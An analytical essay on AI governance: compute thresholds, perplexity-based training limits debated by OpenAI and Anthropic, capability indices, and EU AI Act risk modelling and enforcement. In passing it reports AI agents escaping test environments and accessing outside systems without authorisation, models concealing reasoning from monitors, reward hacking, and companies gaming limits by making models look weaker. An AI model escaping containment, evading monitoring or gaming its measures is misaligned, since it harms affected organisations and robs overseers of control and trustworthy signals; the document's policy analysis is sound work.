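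In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed how far the link between training compute and capability had weakened. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that had led the field, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In the discussion thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN wrote that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have exceeded 10^26 operations.

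California's law applies to any developer that has trained a system with more than 10^26 operations, so Anthropic probably still has to publish a safety framework. But the law requires a separate report only for new systems above that threshold, and some of the world's most capable systems evidently fall below it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25. If efficiency keeps growing fivefold a year, that tenfold cut would offset only about 17 months of efficiency gains.

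In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on one system. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for producing training data, uses that a count for one training run mostly leaves out.

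This would be a bigger problem for an international agreement than for a reporting law. As backslashN explains, the Plan A proposal would publish new training methods, on the theory that inspectors could watch every computer cluster large enough to use them. If much smaller clusters are enough, inspectors will miss some. Nesov thinks the damage depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, which the disclosure does not reveal.

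The count of training operations is also ambiguous, because chips can calculate with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Nesov notes that 8-bit operations run 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones on Nvidia's newest design, so two companies could use the same chips for the same time and report very different totals.

### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures the result of pretraining instead of the resources that went into it. For a text of N tokens,

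perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the system gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the system gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. These multiply to 1/256. The average negative logarithm is ln 256 ÷ 4, or 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average the system was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1.

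Researchers usually quote the average before the last step, 1.39 here, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. OpenAI measured this loss on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. It was 0.904 for GPT-4o, a system from 2024, and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public system in November 2026. An unreleased system reached 0.732.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published these figures and argued that companies should use perplexity as a shared measure. A system that predicts text well can also compress it well, and Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. Perplexity remains useful after systems answer every question on a benchmark correctly. It might also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test, and a company can calculate it before reinforcement learning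 begins.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to cross each one only once they can monitor AI systems well enough. One possible milestone for monitoring is a successor to today's practice of reading a system's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

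Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and said that passing each threshold should require proof of adequate safeguards. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

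### A sharp bend in the curve

When a limit starts to bind depends on how fast loss is falling. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the old rate, this would take 17 and 28 months. A limit of 0.70 would therefore start to bind early in 2027 at the recent rate, but not until 2028 at the old rate.

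*gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the bend appeared because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part shows OpenAI catching up and should flatten. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher, suspects the shape partly reflects how OpenAI made the measurements. The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI's sample of code was small and that the older figures may not allow for a change in how the company divides text into tokens.

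Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published in reply, show a smaller speedup than OpenAI's. Its models' loss fell by about 0.018 a year from March 2023 to February 2025. From April to November 2026 it fell by about 0.043 a year (2.4 times the earlier rate) if we count an unreleased system, and by about 0.022 a year (1.3 times) if we count only public ones. The companies used different test texts, so the amounts are not comparable, but it seems likely that much of the sevenfold jump was particular to OpenAI.

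### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. According to 机器之心, his main evidence is that loss does not measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. The table compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| System | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
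|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was far more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, though their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

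Pachocki had already listed this problem, along with the difficulty of comparing companies, the lack of a link to practical tests, and uncertainty about how low loss can go. He also asked for "other measurements" alongside perplexity. Kaplan's table is a strong argument against relying on loss alone, but Pachocki had not proposed doing that.

Kaplan's point about gaming is harder to answer. Under a limit, a company would want its system to look like a worse predictor than it is. It could change the final phase of training, add a second training goal, or let the format of the test text drift from the formats the system was trained on. This would cost the company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. By contrast, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie to get a lower score on a broad capability test.

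Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a system could be very capable without ever producing the letter Z, but its perplexity would be infinite if it gave Z a probability of zero. A less extreme change could also make a system look weaker. Suppose a system with a loss of 0.70 were made to assign a probability of one in a million to one token in every hundred. Each of those tokens would add 13.8 to the sum of negative logarithms, raising the average loss to 0.83 and making the system look weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra.

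Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly retraining a system to bring out abilities it seems to lack. They are less sure that anyone could define gaming. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a system to predict several tokens at once, and the system's perplexity could get worse as a side effect.

How a system splits text into tokens affects its perplexity, even if everyone is honest. Suppose two systems each give a word a probability of 1/16, but one treats the word as a single token and the other as two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each. Perplexity is 16 for the first system and 4 for the second, although they predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's systems use more tokens per word than OpenAI's and would therefore appear closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss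 per character would remove this difference. Companies would also need a common test text that none of them had trained on, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could provide fairly easily.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller systems. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a scoring flaw in even one can teach a system to maximise its score instead of doing the task. Kaplan's evidence comes from four Claude models that went through later training together. In an automated test for misbehaviour, where lower scores are better, they scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from smallest to largest.

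This is weak support, as Kaplan partly concedes. It covers only four systems, and the best-behaved one was also the most likely to notice that it was in a test. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that systems with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to improve as well. Neither company has shown which danger is greater, and a limit on perplexity assumes that it is the loss of monitoring.

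### Whether a flawed limit is worth having

Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit, provided an independent body judged compliance. The limit doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which they see as a reason to add other limits. But they think today's pretrained systems may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that outperforms human researchers, which could then get around the limit.

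Larsen and colleagues worry more about what they call overhang. A limit on perplexity would stop companies from using better training methods but not from finding them. If efficiency grew fivefold during a year under the limit, a company could make the whole fivefold jump soon after the limit ended. Someone might also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues think the delay is worthwhile unless the harm from the later jump outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and they would prefer to restrict research on training methods too.

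Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, sides more with Kaplan. He would give at least as much attention to how much AI development is done by AI and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

### Composite indices

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after training. The index that Epoch AI publishes assumes that one number, C, describes a system's general ability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, s. The expected score on a benchmark is

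1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

If D is 160 and s is 0.1 (invented figures), a system with a C of 150 should score 27% and one with a C of 170 should score 73%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from published results, so it does not need results for every system on the same benchmarks, and it can add harder benchmarks as systems start to score near the top of the old ones. The index reflects gains from reinforcement learning that loss does not measure.

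Building an index like Epoch's requires many more decisions than measuring loss does, and two careful groups can get different answers. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on Epoch's index and 169.9 on Anthropic's version, for which the company tests Claude in its best internal setup. The highest score on Epoch's index rose by 12.5 points between August 2025 and June 2026, so the gap of 7.4 points equals about six months of progress at that rate. A company whose model is near a threshold could choose whichever version put the model on the side it preferred. Epoch's own scores are also uncertain, with a range of about 159 to 165 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

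Measuring capability on a single scale also assumes that abilities rise together. A system that got much better at hacking but worse in other areas might keep the same score, even though GovAI's estimate of the risk from worms depended on hacking skill.

Trends in the index can mislead too. A late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) separates the index by company. The best overall score began rising about twice as fast in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI. Anthropic had a similar speed-up in late 2025. The writer suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI that helps with research, which would be a much better reason to expect further acceleration. The index does not show which explanation is correct.

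The measures also disagree about 2026, when the trend in loss bent sharply but the trends in the composite indices did not. METR suggested on 5 December that systems differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR offered this explanation as a hypothesis and had reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports.

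### What a small change in loss stands for

Loss averages over every token, easy or hard. Suppose one token in a hundred is a difficult step in a program, and a new system raises its probability from 10% to 90%. Loss falls by 0.01 × ln 9, or 0.022, which is a year's progress at the 2022 to 2025 rate. Raising the probability of every token by about 2% lowers loss by the same amount. Getting the difficult steps right might let the system finish programs it used to get wrong, while slightly better guesses everywhere might make no visible difference.

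Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, made the related objection to OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Someone who sets a limit at 0.70 is therefore guessing what a system at 0.70 can do, and others can't tell from the number what that guess was. Someone building a detailed attack model would at least have to name the abilities that matter.

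How accurate a capability threshold needs to be depends on the action it triggers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of systems above a threshold are dangerous. Requiring a safety report costs $1 million per system and prevents $100 million of harm if the system is dangerous, so it is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 1%. Halting a system costs $5 billion and prevents $10 billion of harm if the system is dangerous, so it is worthwhile only when the chance is above 50%. The threshold is therefore accurate enough to trigger a report but not a halt. A better index that raised the share of dangerous systems above the threshold to 40% would change neither decision, though a direct test of dangerous abilities might.

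A reporting rule can still miss dangerous systems below its compute threshold. Officials should want reports on systems below the threshold too if more than 1% of them are dangerous. When almost every leading system used more than 10^26 operations, a lawmaker could reasonably assume that the dangerous share was tiny. Anthropic's disclosure makes that hard to believe, and lowering the threshold would help only until training methods improved again. A rule based on a company's total spending on AI research would probably last longer, since Kaplan expects companies to keep needing large amounts of compute for experiments.

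A rule that halts development needs more than a better single-number measure of capability. Pachocki's proposal lets companies cross a limit once they can monitor their systems well enough, which perplexity does not measure. Kaplan suggests testing whether a system can evade monitoring, and having a company wait some days before using a new system in its own research. Both companies have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of their own staff. Those evaluators could examine an unreleased system directly, regardless of its loss.

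## European rules that require AI risk modelling

European rules already call for more than a single risk estimate from some developers. The AI Act usually requires companies whose systems pass its compute threshold to assess and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 calls for them to model those risks.

### What the Code asks for

Measure 3.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced systems, requires a company to model each serious risk it has identified. The modelling must use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", build on scenarios the company has already written, and take account of test results and other evidence. Measure 2.2 calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail. The Code does not specify which methods count as state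 of the art or how much detail is appropriate.

According to the Code's preamble, the detail in a company's documentation should be proportionate to the risk, and a company may use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule the risk out. This exception resembles Phillips's idea of a requisite model. For example, a company does not need a forty-step model of a cyberattack if its system cannot write working code. But few companies with a leading system could rule out a risk conclusively, and the Code does not specify when the others can stop adding detail to their models.

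Other measures weaken the link between the risk model and the decision. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of probability and severity, which may be a range of percentages and euros or just a word such as "moderate". Under Measure 4.1, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable using measurable capability tiers with a safety margin. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. A company could therefore build an elaborate risk model and still base its release decision almost entirely on a capability test. It must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, so the risk model's influence depends on how closely the Commission reads that explanation.

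The Act is binding, but companies may show that they comply with it without following the voluntary Code, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that the Act's compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of AI models, many of them far from the most advanced.

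### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to inspect AI models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

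The first hard case is accidents during testing. That summer an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI must remain under human direction* that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the Commission's AI Office reportedly found insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research. If they are right, a company could leave escapes during testing out of its required risk models, much as Rasmussen's team left out fires.

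The Commission's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies how they had changed their risk assessments after the incidents. That request is closer to Measure 3.3, but it concerns what the companies learned and does not settle how detailed a risk model has to be.

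### What companies had promised

Most companies started with weak safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The median was 16% for risk identification, the category that includes risk modelling. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion in that category would have scored 47%, so a large part of the shortfall cannot be due to missing science.

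Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. This matters more than the modelling score because a company without a limit on acceptable risk has nothing to compare its estimate with, however detailed its model.

The assessment has some weaknesses. The assessors worked for SaferAI, which builds AI risk models, and adapted their criteria from a framework one of them had helped write. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. They also finished months before enforcement began, and companies may have improved their frameworks since.

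In a post on the Alignment Forum, Jan and Charbel (2025) argued that the Code's undefined wording gave outside researchers an opportunity, because companies would in theory have to use a better method if researchers published one. They noted that people had discussed many of the dangers for years without modelling them rigorously, and urged researchers to turn informal scenarios into formal models and agree on the best methods.

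This is a good argument for modelling dangers that nobody has modelled yet. It is a weaker argument for refining existing models, because "state of the art" can easily be taken to mean the most elaborate published method. A cautious company lawyer might then insist on a hundred parameters when six would be enough. Researchers who want to shape the standard could try to show which simple models lead to the same release decisions as complicated ones.

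### Doubts about complexity

Specialists did not agree on a standard in 2026 either. Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, who doubted that current data justify more complex models. In many areas the evidence is sparse or biased, and expert judgement may not make up for it. The experts feared that finer detail would give a false sense of accuracy and make results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

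The case for using few parameters rests largely on the links between them. Jackson and colleagues warn that uncertainty about how strong these links are may defeat the purpose of adding them. In the official's four-factor estimate of cybercrime, if an expert can say only that the correlation is between 0 and 1, the total is uncertain by a factor of anywhere from 4 to 16, and the official has six new parameters to defend.

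People who built SaferAI's attack models and the Berkeley network helped write the paper. Their doubts about complexity deserve some weight because those doubts count against their own work. But the workshop gathered opinions, and nobody has yet checked simple and complex AI risk models against what later happened.

### Several models instead of one

Participants increasingly agreed that the field will need several models, because different decisions need different model structures and because comparing models built on different assumptions shows which assumptions matter. Jackson and colleagues add that two models can give different estimates of the damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order, and that ranking may be all an official needs.

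Here is an example with invented figures.

| Yearly damage | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With no safeguard | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Prevented by safeguard A | $20 million | $600 million |
| Prevented by safeguard B | $10 million | $500 million |

The models' estimates of total damage differ by a factor of 40, but A prevents more harm than B in both. If the two safeguards cost the same and the official can afford only one, she should choose A. If A instead costs $15 million a year and B costs $2 million, the better choice depends on the model. B has the higher net benefit in Model 1, at $8 million to A's $5 million, while A has the higher net benefit in Model 2, at $585 million to B's $498 million. A correct ranking of the harm prevented is therefore enough to choose between safeguards only when their costs are similar or when the cheaper one also prevents more harm.

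Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging models, as weather forecasters do, with more weight on those that have predicted well. Forecasters can check their models against the weather every day, but there is no such record for catastrophic AI risk, so the weights would be opinions. A plain average of the two models above gives about $1 billion, which is far from both results and comes almost entirely from Model 2. Publishing both results would be more useful to the official.

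Agreement between models is weaker evidence when the modellers share assumptions. For example, the two forecasts of automated AI research agreed, but both were probably too slow.

### Upper bounds for thresholds

For a company, showing that its system is below a risk threshold is harder than comparing safeguards. Participants thought that setting or enforcing thresholds may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. A lower bound or a rough sense of direction may be enough for choosing among safeguards.

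An upper bound does not always need a detailed model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the threshold is a 1% yearly chance of a major attack. In one scenario, there is a 10% chance that a group tries. It must then get around the system's safeguards (10%), complete a difficult technical step (5%) and avoid detection (50%). Multiplying these gives a 0.025% chance of a successful attack. If the company has good evidence only for the chance of an attempt and the chance of completing the technical step, it can assume the other two steps succeed. The upper bound is then 0.5%, which is still below the threshold.

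Leaving out a step that an attacker must complete can only raise the estimate, so a short chain is safe here, provided the remaining numbers are not too low. However, leaving out a whole scenario lowers the estimate. Two more scenarios of the same size would bring the total to about 1.5%, above the threshold. For a release decision, a company should therefore cover more scenarios before dividing any of them into finer steps.

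Upper bounds have a drawback too, because if a company makes a pessimistic assumption at every point, almost any capable system may appear to cross the threshold. The US government's 1957 study of the worst possible reactor accident had a similar problem.

### Planning without ranking the dangers

Some choices may not require probabilities. A government can ask who would detect an AI system that had copied itself to rented computers, and who would have the legal power to shut it down, without knowing how likely such copying is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to extreme risks from AI. It objects to registers that rank dangers by likelihood and impact, such as Britain's. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not anticipate a virus that spreads through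 people without symptoms.

Their alternative draws on robust decision making, in which planners describe many possible futures, test each option in all of them, and look for options that do acceptably in most. They then watch for agreed signs that the plan needs revising. Analysts usually run a computer simulation for each future, but Mengesha and colleagues used simple ratings.

The researchers chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they picked three yes-or-no dimensions. For cyberattacks, these were whether someone intended the harm, whether access to the AI was concentrated in a few hands, and whether the AI acted without human approval. They then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations. This would give 32 scenarios across the four kinds of crisis, but the finished library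 has 28 or 29 (the paper gives both figures).

The dimensions are meant to stop planners from filling the list with whatever worries them most. For example, an American list of 15 planning scenarios included 12 about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities officials drew from it.

The next step was to list 65 capabilities a government might need, such as cutting off an AI system's access to computing power. The matrix has a row for each capability and a column for each scenario. For each pair, raters answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the capability would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate the capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

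A government then chooses a rule for reading the matrix. A simplified matrix with invented effectiveness ratings shows how the rule affects the result.

| Capability | Loss of control | Power concentration | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agencies | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Cutting off computing power | Major | Major | Negligible | Partial |

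Under a "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in each scenario where it helps at least partly and has no severe side effects. Assuming neither capability has severe side effects, coordination counts in all four scenarios and the cut-off counts in three. Under a stricter rule that counts only major effects, the cut-off counts in two scenarios and coordination in none.

The pilot study showed a similar pattern. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. But under the rule that counted only major effects, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32%. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, so a government with most of them might still fail. Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with cheap steps, such as naming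 a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking its contacts with AI companies in advance.

They rightly treat the rankings as tentative, because they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and did the rating themselves. Each rating is simple, but the method is large. The full matrix would have 1,820 pairs and require up to 9,100 ratings from each rater. Most of the method's detail comes from the number of pairs it covers.

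The method also doesn't avoid probabilities entirely. Counting every scenario once gives them all equal weight, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. If a planner added three more biological scenarios to the table above, the cut-off would help in three of seven instead of three of four. Whether a measure is worth its cost also depends on likelihood. Suppose a coordination centre costs $5 million a year and would save $10 billion in any of the four crises. It is worth having if the yearly chance of such a crisis is above 0.05%. The method's real advantage is that planners need only a very rough estimate of that chance.

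Release decisions under the Code are less suited to this approach. Naming a lead agency does little harm if no crisis comes, but withholding a useful system means losing its benefits in every future where it would have been safe. There may be no option that works acceptably in every future, in which case the company has to judge how likely the bad ones are.

### Too much detail and too little

Companies write the risk models that the Commission will use to judge them, so they have reasons to choose a level of detail that suits them. They could, for example, submit more detail than the Commission can check. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led the Code's drafting wanted a safety unit of 100 people.

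The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among large-scale dangers. As a rough example with invented workloads, suppose ten companies each submit three scenarios for each of these four dangers, with 50 estimates per scenario, as in SaferAI's ransomware exercise. Checking all 6,000 estimates at an hour each would take one person about 3.5 years. If every company revised its models four times a year, the work would take 14 people, a third of the safety staff. With ten times as many estimates, it would take about 140 people, the size of the whole office.

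Companies can also be vague. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important actions, including pausing development. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry. Some discretion is sensible when the science is uncertain, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise worded this vaguely. A company can also combine the two tactics by following hundreds of pages of modelling with the conclusion that the risk is "moderate".

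Measure 7.2 of the Code is already a partial remedy. It requires a company to report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold, which is close to requiring a switching point. For example, a company might write that release is acceptable as long as fewer than one in ten determined users can get around its safeguards. The AI Office could test that claim without checking thousands of estimates.

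### What better rules would cost

Jackson and colleagues recommend that modellers record the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it. Someone can then check incident reports and usage records for signs that an assumption has failed. Keeping this record takes little work for a short model, but nobody reads the record for a long one. The AI Office could limit the requirement to assumptions whose failure would change the release decision.

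Written assumptions also create legal risk. A company that describes a route to harm before it has a fix may face a lawsuit if someone later uses that route. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for companies that disclose in good faith. Such protection could also cover a company that knew about a danger and did little, so it should probably expire if the company does not act within a set time.

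Independent review would help with both kinds of evasion. Participants thought an organisation that helps a company build its model should not later audit it, and some wanted companies to produce the basic models and outsiders to challenge them. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) already provides for independent experts to help evaluate AI models. The main difficulty is a shortage of experts, which SaferAI encountered when it recruited its panel. In such a small field, reviewers will often know the people whose work they review. Assigning reviewers at random would reduce a company's influence over the choice, though some reviewers would know less about the particular danger.

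Publishing everything would make review easier, but a detailed attack model may help attackers. Participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general findings and trusted technical bodies see the sensitive details. They thought a model's structure was often more useful and less dangerous to share than its numbers. If companies shared only the structure, outsiders could notice a missing scenario but not a wrong estimate. This limitation matters because a critic found the faults in the first AI 2027 model by running its published code. Companies could reduce the problem by also publishing the switching point for each decision (the value at which the decision would change), which would rarely help an attacker.

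Participants did not agree on how often companies should update their risk models, but they generally thought that new evidence, such as a much more capable system or a new kind of attack, should trigger an update. A fixed schedule may be too slow when AI changes quickly and wasteful when it does not. However, anyone can see when a company has missed a deadline, whereas the company has to judge for itself whether new evidence is important enough to require an update. The Code sensibly combines both approaches for safety frameworks, requiring a review every 12 months, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think the framework no longer works.

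Detailed models are hard to update often. Updating a single scenario four times a year would take a panel like SaferAI's 32 weeks, and simulated experts are not yet reliable enough to replace the panel. Until they are, a rule that requires prompt updates will favour models with few parameters.
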